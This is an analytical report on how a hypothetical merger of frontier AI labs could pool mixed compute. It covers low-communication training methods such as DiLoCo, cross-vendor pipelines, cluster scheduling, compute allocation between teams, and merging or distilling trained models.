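The best evidence that a lab can train one frontier model at more than one site comes from Google. According to its 2023 technical report, Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, synchronously on TPU v4 chips in several data centres. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes the same approach with several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips. But Google used a single type of chip in each case and had its own fast network between the sites. A merged lab would start with clusters built by different cloud companies, and it might have to wait for new fibre before it could copy Google's method.

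### Exchanging weights less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 for sites with slow connections. It works in rounds:

1. Every site receives a copy of the same global weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old global weights, and the sites average these differences.
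4. An "outer" update uses the averaged difference to change the global weights, and every site starts the next round from the result.

If a weight starts a round at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.44 and 0.48, plain averaging would set it to 0.46, an average decrease of 0.04. DiLoCo multiplies that average change by an outer learning rate and adds momentum, which continues some of the movement from earlier rounds. DiLoCo's method produced much better models than plain averaging.

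Charles and colleagues tested whether DiLoCo still works as models grow. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, trying many settings for each, and used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. In the main experiments, the copies exchanged weights every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with ordinary synchronous training.

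| Model size | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The paper concludes that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models get larger. This is clearly true up to 2.4 billion weights, but with four copies of the model, the gap between the two methods was no smaller at 10 billion. The advantage with two copies probably comes from the extra momentum, because DiLoCo with only one copy did just as well at 10 billion.

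Going by the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their synchronous runs, a lab training with four copies would need about 6% more compute to make up for a loss 0.3% higher. If compute grows fivefold a year, 6% is worth about two weeks, a small deduction from a break-even delay of seven months. With eight copies, the penalty was about 25% more compute at 2.4 billion weights, though it was shrinking as the models grew.

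In return, the sites need far less bandwidth. In Charles and colleagues' simulation of the 671-billion-weight model, ordinary training needed 324 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing half the time, while DiLoCo needed 4.3 if the sites exchanged weights every hundred steps.

DiLoCo also handles large batches better than ordinary training does. A lab that adds chips to finish a run sooner usually has to increase the batch size, and beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token. In the experiments, doubling or quadrupling the batch size harmed ordinary training much more than it harmed DiLoCo.

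### Letting fast sites carry on

DiLoCo's sites still wait for one another at the end of each round. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed most of this waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips, which they call a learner, trains without stopping. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the global weights. It divides the model into 24 fragments and updates one at each step, so the network carries a small, steady flow of data.

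The syncer can update a fragment as soon as one learner has reported, but it first waits briefly for others if there is time. Learners that have processed more text count for more in the average. A learner that has been down for a long time can rejoin by copying the weights from a healthy one.

The researchers tried this on two generations of TPU at once, v5p and either v5e or v6e (the paper is inconsistent), with four learners on each. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. They trained a model with 2 billion weights on 26 billion tokens and averaged its scores on text and image tests.

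| When the syncer updated the model | Share of time spent on useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one reported, plus a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Not waiting kept the chips busy but produced a clearly worse model. A short wait recovered nearly all of the lost quality without reducing speed. However, both generations of chip came from Google, which also wrote their software. A merged lab would have to coordinate chips that differ much more.

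Douillard and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight learners spread across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), reports that the connections carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper itself calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a lab planning a large run would arrange for more bandwidth.

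Decoupled training produced models of similar quality to ordinary training in tests at up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, the decoupled model averaged 68.0 on text, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on images, compared with 56.2.

A merged lab might also value the method because bigger clusters break down more often. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, ordinary training used 58% of its capacity for useful work, even though it could drop the broken chips and continue with the rest. Training with eight decoupled learners used 88%. The experiments ran on thousands of real chips with simulated failures, so nobody has shown that the method can handle everything that goes wrong in a million-chip cluster.

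### Chips from different vendors in one run

Mixing vendors adds a communication problem because Nvidia's and AMD's libraries for collective communication don't work with each other's chips. General-purpose libraries such as Gloo work with both, but they copy the data from the accelerator to main memory before sending it, and copy it back at the other end.

*HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that avoids these copies. The CPU directs the transfer, but the data goes straight from the accelerator's memory to the network. Each vendor's chips add up numbers using that vendor's own library. HetCCL moved data 17 to 19 times as fast as Gloo. Training improved by only 9% for a model with 3 billion weights and 17% for one with 8 billion, because the chips spent most of each step computing.

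Researchers usually combine chips from different vendors by splitting the model instead of the batch. In pipeline parallelism, one group of chips computes the first layers and passes the results to another group, which computes the next layers. Each group can use a single make of chip, and only neighbouring groups need to communicate.

There is also less data to send. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 billion weights. At two bytes per number, the results passed between two groups of chips come to 67 megabytes for each text of 4,096 tokens, or about 33 gigabytes for a batch of 2 million tokens, while the model's weights would take up 200 gigabytes. The chips can also send the results piece by piece while they work on the next text.

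A pipeline is only as fast as its slowest group of chips, so faster chips need more of the model's layers, but they may not have enough memory to hold them. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) describes a test with a 32-layer model and chips from two unnamed vendors. One vendor's chips were nearly twice as fast in practice but had half as much memory. Dividing the layers by speed gave the fast chips 21 layers, and they ran out of memory. Dividing them by memory gave the fast chips 8 layers and left them idle 59% of the time. With that second split, the combined system ran at 35% of the sum of the two groups' separate speeds, which was slower than the slower chips alone.

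Meng and colleagues' program, MemX, searches for a better division. It can also have the chips with little memory discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which takes longer but saves memory. MemX compared 31,240 configurations in 26.5 seconds, while measuring them all would have taken an estimated 17 days. Its predictions of speed and memory use were off by 12% on average. The team took real measurements on only 20 GPUs and simulated the larger clusters.

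In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues at the company Zettabyte AI put eight Nvidia H200s and eight AMD MI325Xs in one pipeline. The mixed system ran at 98% of the Nvidia-only speed for one model and 94% for another. These figures are presumably per GPU, since the mixed system had twice as many GPUs as the Nvidia-only one. The AMD chips were slightly slower to begin with, so this is close to the best possible result. But training often froze during development, and the researchers needed a lot of debugging to make it stable.

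Tang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory ran the largest experiments. They used four unnamed types of chip and up to 2,432 chips at once, though the largest run did not include all four types. They compared the performance of each mixed cluster with the combined performance of its chips in separate single-type clusters.

| Experiment | Model | Chips | Speed compared with uniform clusters | Evidence on loss |
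|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 100 billion weights | 768 of three types | 109% of the sum with a larger batch, 90% with the same batch | No final loss for the mixed run |
| Tang and colleagues | 100 billion | 1,024 of four types | 104% with a larger batch, 77% with the same batch | No final loss for the mixed run |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 and 7 billion | 8 Nvidia and 8 AMD | 98% and 94% of Nvidia alone | Loss curves nearly identical for 500 steps |
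| Douillard and colleagues | 2 billion | Two generations of TPU | 100% useful time, against 84% when learners waited | Similar test scores after 26 billion tokens |

A result above 100% is possible because some of the chips performed poorly in uniform clusters. One type had the highest theoretical speed but little memory, so it processed fewer tokens than two types with lower theoretical speeds. In the mixed pipeline, chips with plenty of memory took the early layers, which have to store more intermediate results, so the others could run closer to full speed. Labs whose chips already suit their models are unlikely to see this gain.

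The drop to 77% shows how much the result depends on batch size. A pipeline is partly idle at the start and end of each batch, while it fills and empties. In a common arrangement with 16 groups of chips, the idle share is about 19% with a batch of 64 pieces and 6% with 256. A larger batch therefore makes the chips look more efficient, but the model may learn less from each token, which Tang and colleagues did not measure.

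The way the engineers divided the work affected training speed more than the connection did. In a run with 1,408 chips of two types, each step took 26% longer when every group had the same number of layers, and 10% longer when data went through the computers' main memory.

Even the 2,432-chip run was small by frontier standards. If it matched the combined speed of its separate clusters, it processed about 347,000 tokens a second, or 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The hypothetical 50,000-accelerator run described earlier would perform 100 times as many operations a second. Anthropic and SpaceX planned to hand over more than 130 times as many chips as Tang and colleagues used. These experiments also measured speed over short periods, but a frontier run has to stay stable for months.

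A pipeline across vendors would also be awkward for American labs whose chips are in separate data centres, because every batch would have to cross between them. Something like DiLoCo looks more suitable, since each site could train the same model with its own software and communication library and send only weights to the others. The labs would still have to implement the model for each type of chip, and Google's experiments give no direct evidence that TPUs at one site would work well with Nvidia GPUs at another.

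### When chips disagree about the numbers

Different makes of chip round numbers differently, so in synchronous training, copies of the weights that should be identical could drift apart. DiLoCo limits the drift by regularly resetting every site to the same weights.

Rounding can also change which parts of a model process a token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.4999, a tiny difference in rounding can reverse their order and send the token to a different expert. This can change the result by much more than the rounding error itself.

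Tang and colleagues checked each type of chip by training a 20-billion-weight model for 300 steps and comparing its loss with that on Nvidia A100s. The average difference ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%, and they accepted anything below 1.5%. This test would catch a badly broken operation but not a subtle error. At a loss of 2, a 1.2% difference is 0.024, nearly five times the size of the error in the earlier porting example, which wasted 5% of the compute. Some of the difference may be harmless noise that disappears over a long run, but 300 steps are too few to tell.

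### Why reinforcement learning suits a mixed fleet

Reinforcement learning is easier to split between different makes of chip than pretraining is, because some chips can generate attempts at tasks while others use them to train the model. The chips generating attempts don't have to exchange weight changes with one another, so a faster chip just produces more attempts.

The two pools from the first example could therefore work at their full combined speed without splitting the learning between them, provided that generation makes up at least 37.5% of the work. That is the slower pool's share of the combined speed (600 of 1,600 units). The slower pool would only generate, while the faster pool would do all the learning and any remaining generation. This assumes that the pools' relative speeds are the same for both kinds of work. Even chips that cannot train a model, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño,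 could contribute by generating.

The attempts are also small. A 10,000-token attempt takes up about 80 kilobytes if the lab stores four bytes for each token and four for its probability, so ten thousand attempts would take up about 800 megabytes. The learning chips still have to send out new weights, which are far larger, but the generating chips can keep using a slightly older version until the new one arrives. Their attempts become less useful if that version is too old.

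Numerical differences can still cause errors in RL when one set of chips generates attempts and another is used to train on them. Many RL methods compare the probability that the current model gives an attempt with the probability it had when it was generated. If the training chips computed a probability 0.1% higher for every token, a 1,000-token attempt would appear about 2.7 times as likely (1.001 to the power of 1,000), and training would treat this as a change in the model even if the model were unchanged. Engineers can limit how much any one attempt counts, or recompute the original probabilities on the training chips, which takes extra compute.

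None of the experiments above tested RL on chips from several vendors, so the case for it depends mostly on how the method works. The chips that generate outputs need only inference software for the joint model, and Anthropic already serves its models on three makes of chip. Merged labs could therefore pool much of their compute for RL before they shared a training stack, as long as they agreed on which model to train.

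## Scheduling studies and the division of a mixed chip fleet

A merged lab could give each type of chip the work it does best instead of training one model on all of its chips at once. For example, it could train its next model on Nvidia GPUs while using TPUs to answer customers' requests. Computer scientists have tested this kind of planning, called scheduling, on small clusters and in simulations. In 2026, the Chinese internet company Alibaba also released six months of records from a very large mixed fleet. None of this research covers a merger of AI labs, but it gives some idea of how much the lab could gain and what obstacles it would face.

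### The allocation problem

Let x(j,i) be the share of chip type i that the lab gives to job j, and let T(j,i) be the speed of job j if it had all the chips of that type. Each job also has a weight, w(j), for how much the lab values its output. The lab wants to choose the shares that

maximise the sum over all j and i of w(j) × x(j,i) × T(j,i)

under the condition that the shares of each chip type are not negative and add up to at most 1.

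Suppose the lab has two pools of chips and two jobs: running small training experiments and generating attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of each job each pool could do in a day if it did nothing else.

| Pool | Experiments | RL attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 million |
| B | 3 | 4 million |

Pool A is faster at both jobs. If each pool spends half its time on each, the lab gets 7.5 experiments and 5 million attempts a day. But in the time it takes to run one experiment, pool A could generate only half a million attempts, while pool B could generate 1.3 million. A therefore has a comparative advantage in experiments. If B only generates attempts and A spends a sixth of its time generating them too, the lab still gets 5 million attempts a day, and A can run 10 experiments, a third more than before on the same chips.

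The best division depends on the weights. If a million attempts are worth as much as one experiment, A should only run experiments and B should only generate. If a million attempts are worth more than two experiments, both pools should only generate. Maximizing a weighted sum can therefore leave an important job with no chips, so real schedulers usually add a minimum for each job or give priority to whichever job is doing worst.

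### Tests on small clusters

*Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2020) describes Gavel, a scheduler based on a similar formula. The researchers had found that Nvidia's V100 was nearly ten times as fast as its older K80 at training an image classifier, but only twice as fast at training a small game-playing program. Gavel measures each job's speed on each type of GPU, calculates how much time the job should spend on each, and moves jobs between GPUs every few minutes to match.

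Gavel runs each job on a fixed number of GPUs. *Sia* (Jayaram Subramanya, Arfeen et al., 2023) describes a scheduler that can also change that number while a job is running.

| Scheduler | Test | GPUs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavel | Real cluster | 48 of three types | Average job took 3.6 hours instead of 5.0; a batch of 100 jobs took 17.7 hours instead of 21.3 |
| Gavel | Simulation | 108 of three types | Average job finished up to 3.5 times as fast |
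| Sia | Real cluster | 44 of three types | Average job took half as long as with Gavel |
| Sia | Simulation | 64 of three types | Average job took 30% to 93% less time than with Gavel or another earlier scheduler |

The simulations of Gavel and Sia came within 5% of the results on real clusters, so they seem trustworthy at this size. But the largest gains in the table are in waiting time, which can improve much more than output does. In a simple queue that is busy 90% of the time, making the machine 10% faster halves the average time from submitting a job to finishing it. The batch of 100 jobs is a better guide to how much extra work a merged lab could do. On that batch, Gavel completed about 20% more work per hour.

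Moving jobs also takes time, because each one has to save its state and restart. This took 25 to 250 seconds for the models in the Sia tests. In a simulation with bursts of up to 100 new jobs an hour, Gavel swapped jobs so often that the average job took 11.3 hours, compared with 0.7 hours under Sia. A merged lab moving a job between makes of chip would also have to convert the checkpoint, so it would probably do better to choose a type of chip for each job and keep the job on it.

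Both teams used only Nvidia GPUs, so every job could run on every type without new code. In a merged lab, many of the speeds in the formula would be zero until somebody ported the software, and others would be unknown. Sia tests each new job briefly on every type of GPU, and *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes skipping these tests by looking up similar past jobs. These lookups would help less after a merger, since each lab has records only for the chips it has used.

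Newer systems apply the same idea to language models. *HetRL* (2025) divides reinforcement learning into small tasks and assigns them to different types of GPU. It reports up to 9.17 times the throughput of earlier RL systems, but a merged lab should not expect an average gain close to that.

### What happened at Alibaba

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Alibaba records, which cover 155,410 GPUs from several vendors and 14 million jobs from 81 departments. The data come from production, but many of the researchers work for Alibaba and were partly evaluating their own system.

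The departments rarely let the scheduler choose a chip. More than 99% of jobs required a particular GPU model, compared with 6% in an older Alibaba trace described by Weng, Xiao and colleagues in *MLaaS in the Wild*, and fewer than 1% used more than one type of GPU. The users had more or less divided the fleet by comparative advantage themselves. Newer GPUs such as Nvidia's H800 ran almost nothing but generative AI, while older ones mostly ran recommendation and image-recognition models.

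They also avoided chips with poor software. One non-Nvidia chip, which the paper calls XPU-A, had twice the memory of Nvidia's H20 and a 37% higher theoretical speed, but it ran generative models at only 80% of the H20's speed because its kernels did not suit the hardware. After Alibaba's engineers rewrote important kernels, XPU-A matched the H20 on several language models, and demand for it from high-priority jobs rose 2.5-fold. A merged lab would have to keep updating its speed estimates, because a chip that runs a job slowly may only need better code.

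Idle chips were often scattered across network switches, but large jobs run best when all their GPUs connect to the same switch, which in Alibaba's tests gave 27% more bandwidth for collective communication. At one point the fleet had room for 15 jobs of 256 H20s each if each job could be spread across switches, but only 4 if each had to stay on one. The formula above does not account for this because it treats chips of one type as interchangeable. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of well-connected chips, and a lab could not assemble those from whichever chips were idle.

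The records leave out the pretraining of very large models, which Li and colleagues say typically happens on dedicated clusters. The largest generative AI job in them used just over 2,000 high-end GPUs. So the best evidence on sharing a mixed fleet covers most of a lab's work, but not the final training run.

### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $2 billion on inference and $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of released models cost only about $500 million of that $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (text generated by models for training) and unreleased models. These figures come from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. They exclude what Microsoft spent running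 OpenAI's models in its own products.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the spending that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai reported in their filings with the estimated cost of training their models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% |
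| Z.ai | $216 million | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain. Leaving out MiniMax's video models, for instance, lowers its share to about 12%, though Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound. They also measured spending instead of operations. Chips often sit idle between experimental runs or while somebody fixes a bug, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

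The mix of work may be shifting further towards jobs that can run anywhere. In a forecast for AI 2027, Dean predicts that a leading company will eventually use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating synthetic data and about 20% for training runs. Synthetic data, like RL attempts, can be generated on any chip that already runs the lab's models.

This makes a merger without a common training stack look better than it did when judged only by how large a run each stack could support. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had 4.51 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each uses half of its compute for inference, together they need 2.26 million for inference. DeepMind and Anthropic have 2.77 million between them, so their chips could serve all three labs' customers. OpenAI could then use all of its 1.74 million for research, twice as much as before. At fivefold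 growth, doubling the research compute gains about 5 months, compared with 7 months if the three labs pooled everything perfectly.

The merged lab would have to port OpenAI's models to TPUs and Trainium, but only for inference. Anthropic already serves Claude on both, so this is possible, though not always smooth. The final run and most of the experiments for it would stay on OpenAI's existing stack. TPUs and Trainium chips equivalent to about half a million H100s would be left over for other research.

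### Promises and reserves

In practice the lab couldn't move its chips so freely, because leases limit what it may reassign and customers expect quick answers. *Koi* (2026) describes how an inference provider must decide where to run each job, which type of chip to use, how to split the model and how many copies to run. The provider must also meet a response-time limit for live requests and a deadline for batch jobs. A merged lab would have a mixed fleet in several clouds, and according to *Koi*, which proposes its own solution, no existing system makes all these choices together for such a fleet.

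Google would also need compute for its other commitments. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets roughly half of Google's compute, and that cloud customers and recommender systems use much of the rest.

Demand also rises and falls during the day. Alibaba's departments reserve enough GPUs for their busiest hours, failures and special events. The typical live service used only 6% of its GPUs' computing units. To use the idle capacity, Alibaba pays departments a rebate for releasing GPUs temporarily, and cheap, low-priority jobs run on them until the department wants them back. A low-priority job then has up to 60 seconds to save its work and stop, which takes 13 seconds on average. High-priority jobs alone accounted for 68% of the fleet's allocation, and low-priority jobs raised this to 93%. An allocated chip is not necessarily busy, so the useful work probably rose by a different amount.

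Interrupting some jobs wastes much less computing time than interrupting others. Li and colleagues measure this waste as the number of GPUs multiplied by the time since the job last saved its progress. Stopping a training run on 10,000 chips half an hour after its last save would waste 5,000 chip-hours. If the same chips were generating separate RL attempts that had been running for two minutes on average, stopping them would waste about 330. A merged lab could therefore fill its quiet hours with RL attempts and synthetic data generation.

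Pooling can reduce the number of chips held in reserve. Suppose three labs each keep 30,000 chips for sudden surges in demand. If the surges are independent, random and equally large, a shared reserve of about 52,000 would be as safe as three separate reserves totalling 90,000, because the ups and downs partly cancel out. But every chip in the shared reserve would have to be able to run any lab's model. Pooling would also do little to smooth out daily peaks, since the labs' customers probably work similar hours.

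Experiments are harder to move between types of chip than their share of spending suggests. Researchers want to know whether a change improves the model enough to justify its cost, and the cost depends on the chip. Attention heads of size 64, for example, are a poor fit for current TPUs. Architecture experiments should therefore run on the type of chip that will train the final model. Comparisons of training data are easier to move because they mostly depend on how well the model learns. They only require testing the old and new datasets on the same type of chip.

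Each type also needs its own spares, since a TPU can't replace a broken GPU in a training run. At this scale, keeping separate spares adds very few chips. If every chip fails once a year and takes three days to replace, a pool of 40,000 identical chips would need about 380 spares to make a shortage very unlikely, while four separate pools of 10,000 would need about 440 in total. The difference is 60 chips, or 0.15% of the fleet.

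### When several groups want the same chips

All of these calculations assume that the priority weights are already set. In a merged lab, somebody has to decide whether a coding experiment from one former rival matters more than a new model from another. There are three common ways to set these weights.

The simplest way to divide the fleet is a fixed quota for each group. Alibaba uses quotas, and a merged lab would probably start with them, since each group could keep roughly the chips it brought. Quotas protect small teams from large ones, but they leave chips idle when a group has nothing to run and give some groups chips that would be more useful to others. In a simulation with nine GPUs, Narayanan and colleagues found that dividing each type of GPU among three groups in fixed proportions produced about 17% less total output than Gavel. If the three labs lost that much of their pooled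 compute, their break-even delay would drop from 7 months to less than 6. Nine GPUs are a very small basis for such an estimate, but quotas would cause losses for the same reason in a larger fleet.

Groups could fix some of this by trading, without having to persuade a manager that their work is more important. In the earlier example, suppose one group runs experiments, another generates RL attempts, and each has half of each pool. The first group gives the second its half of pool B in exchange for half of the second group's share of pool A. The first group can then run 9 experiments a day instead of 7.5, and the second can generate 5.5 million attempts instead of 5 million.

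Internal prices make such trades easier, because groups don't have to find a partner who wants the opposite swap. Alibaba charges its departments more for guaranteed GPUs than for ones they may lose at short notice. This worked well for offline inference, where 98.6% of jobs took the cheaper option. But 99.6% of interactive development jobs paid for guaranteed GPUs, even though these jobs used their GPUs least. The programmers did not want to lose unsaved work.

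Also unlike Alibaba's departments, most research groups earn no revenue. They can bid only with budgets from managers, so the argument about chips becomes an argument about budgets. An auction would not settle it either. Narayanan and colleagues point out that an earlier scheduler, which used auctions to trade GPU time, could not guarantee the best allocation. Prices work especially badly for a final training run, because it needs thousands of connected chips for months and half of them would be useless to it.

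A central decision is hard to avoid for that run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. No research group would volunteer that much of its quota, so a manager has to take it from several. But managers depend on the groups for information, and every group has a reason to exaggerate how promising its work is. Google's research teams have fought over compute, and teams that were rivals until recently would have even less reason to trust the person deciding.

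Software can help calculate how to divide a mixed chip fleet. Gavel took less than ten minutes to divide a simulated cluster among 2,048 jobs in several groups. It measured the jobs' speeds instead of relying on the groups' claims, but it can't measure the value of an unfinished research idea.

A merged lab would probably have to combine the three methods. Managers could reserve chips for the final run and for customers, and give every group a small guaranteed quota. The groups could then trade their quotas, and interruptible jobs could use the remaining chips at a low price.

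## Experiments on combining, distilling and reusing trained models

A merged lab would inherit at least one finished frontier model and its customers from each member. It could try to combine those models, train one to do what the others can, or keep them all running until a joint successor was ready. Researchers have run many experiments on the first two options, so the evidence here is better than for most parts of a merger. But nearly all those experiments used small models or models with a common origin, and no published experiment seems to have combined the best models of two rival labs.

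### Why averaging the weights fails

Averaging two models' weights would take the least compute of any way to combine them, because it requires one pass through the weights and no training. It usually fails because two networks can do the same calculation with their weights in a different order.

Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and applies relu, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The network multiplies each result by an output weight and adds them up. Network A computes

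y = relu(x) − relu(−x)

which always equals x. Network B is the same network with its two hidden units swapped.

| | Unit 1: input, output weight | Unit 2: input, output weight | Result for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 3 |
| Network B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B behave identically, yet averaging their weights produces a network that outputs 0 for every input. Swapping B's units back to match A's order before averaging would fix this. The right order is much harder to find in a real network because there are too many arrangements to try them all. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements of its units (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022, *Git Re-Basin*).

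Researchers measure the damage from averaging as a loss barrier. If L is the loss and λ is the share of model B in the mixture, the barrier is the highest value, for any λ between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − λ)A + λB) − [(1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B)]

Two models with a barrier near zero have linear mode connectivity, meaning a lab can mix their weights in any proportion without harming performance.

### Models with a common ancestor

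Averaging models' weights works well when the models began as copies of one trained model and had only a little further training, since their units are still in the same order. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues trained 72 copies of the image model CLIP with different settings. The best copy correctly classified 80.38% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, while the average of all 72 scored 79.97%. The researchers then started with the best copy and added each of the others only if it didn't lower the average's accuracy on a separate set of images. This reached 81.03%, close to the 81.19% they got by running all the models on every image and averaging the outputs, which takes far more computation.

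The same approach works for language models. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, found that merging checkpoints from a single pretraining run improved performance and reduced development costs. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) tested merging on versions of Google's PaLM-2 with up to 64 billion weights. According to *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), the gains from adding models fall roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of models merged.

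The Canadian company Cohere uses averaging to combine the work of separate teams. *Command A* (2025), its report on a model with 111 billion weights, describes how the teams started from one shared model and trained their own versions for coding, safety, other languages and so on. Cohere then averaged the versions, choosing the share of each by hand through trial and error. More complicated merging methods gave no significant improvement. Sometimes one team's version made the others worse, and the cause could be as minor as a difference in formatting. Cohere reduced these conflicts by giving every team some of the other teams' data. Merging was quick, but testing each merged model was slow because the company tracked 500 measures.

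*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar process with reinforcement learning. The developers trained three versions of one model separately on different kinds of task, merged them, and then trained the result a little more.

Former rivals could divide up their work this way without agreeing on a schedule or putting all their data in one place. They would have to agree on the pretrained model that everyone starts from, so this would help with the merged lab's first joint model and later ones, but not with the models the labs already have.

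### Models with no common ancestor

Researchers try to put the units of models trained separately from scratch in matching order before averaging the models. The fastest method that Ainsworth and colleagues tried pairs up the units with the most similar weights and finishes within seconds or minutes. It brought the barrier to zero for sufficiently wide image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. Their largest reduction on ImageNet, which is much harder, was 67%.

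Matching two language models takes more than reordering, because the internal signals in parts of a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all language models) can also be rotated without changing the output. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They trained two small, six-layer models in the style of GPT-2 on the same books. Averaging their weights directly gave a barrier of 4.35. Matching the weights first lowered it to 1.57, and adjusting the match with some extra training lowered it to 0.41.

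Even 0.41 would be far too much for a frontier lab, because the mixture gives the correct next token about a third less probability than the original models do. If doubling the compute lowers the loss by 0.07, as in the earlier porting example, the lab would need nearly 60 times as much compute to make up the difference. These two models also had the same architecture, tokenizer and training data, and were less than a ten-thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to mixtures of experts, but it too assumes that both models share an architecture.

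A newer approach lets both models' calculations run side by side in the same weights. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) search for an ordering of units in which neither model's weights respond to the other's signals, then add the weights together. They successfully merged a network that recognises handwritten digits with one that recognises clothes. The method needs spare width, though less than earlier methods did, and a frontier model trained on trillions of tokens probably has little.

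Rival labs' models also differ in ways that reordering can't fix. One may have 80 layers and the other 120, which leaves 40 layers with no counterpart. Their tokenizers differ too. Row 5,000 of the token table may hold the weights for "river" in one model and for a closing bracket in the other, so averaging the two rows would be meaningless.

In *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer skills from one such family, Alibaba's Qwen, to another, Meta's Llama. They moved only adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task, and trained another network to translate them. The tasks involved finding names and relationships in text. The scores below are averages of F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false answers.

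| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Combining several models' outputs as they run (two methods) | 41.2 and 41.8 |
| FuseLLM, an earlier distillation method | 63.2 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 71.4 |
| Training Llama directly on the tasks | 78.4 |
| Training Qwen directly on the tasks | 84.4 |

The new method beat the other methods for transfer between model families, but Llama did better when the researchers trained it directly on the tasks. A merged lab allowed to pool its members' data could do the same, so it would have little reason to transfer weights between models.

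### Training one model on another's outputs

Distillation avoids these problems because the two models need nothing in common on the inside. In the basic version, a teacher model and a student model read the same text, and at each position both assign a probability to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces the sum over all tokens of

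p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when the two models agree completely. If the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.085. Ordinary pretraining shows a model only which token came next, while here the student also learns which other tokens would have been reasonable.

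A student that learns only from its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher grade them. It normally uses the reverse divergence, which swaps p and q. The lab can estimate the sum from the tokens the student wrote instead of computing it in full. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the penalty for that token is ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39.

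On-policy distillation gives the student far more information than reinforcement learning does. In a typical RL task, an attempt of 10,000 tokens receives a single score at the end, while a teacher can grade every token. Alibaba compared the two methods on a model with 8 billion weights in its 2025 technical report on Qwen3. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and brought the model to 67.6% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but a merged lab would already have its teachers.

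The computation would also be modest at frontier scale. If the teacher and student each had a trillion active weights and the student generated 100 billion tokens, the process would take about 10²⁴ operations, less than 1% of the pretraining run described at the start. This counts about two operations per weight per token for generating, another two for grading, and six for learning. Generating is slower than this count suggests, because chips spend much of the time fetching weights from memory, but the project would still be small for a frontier lab.

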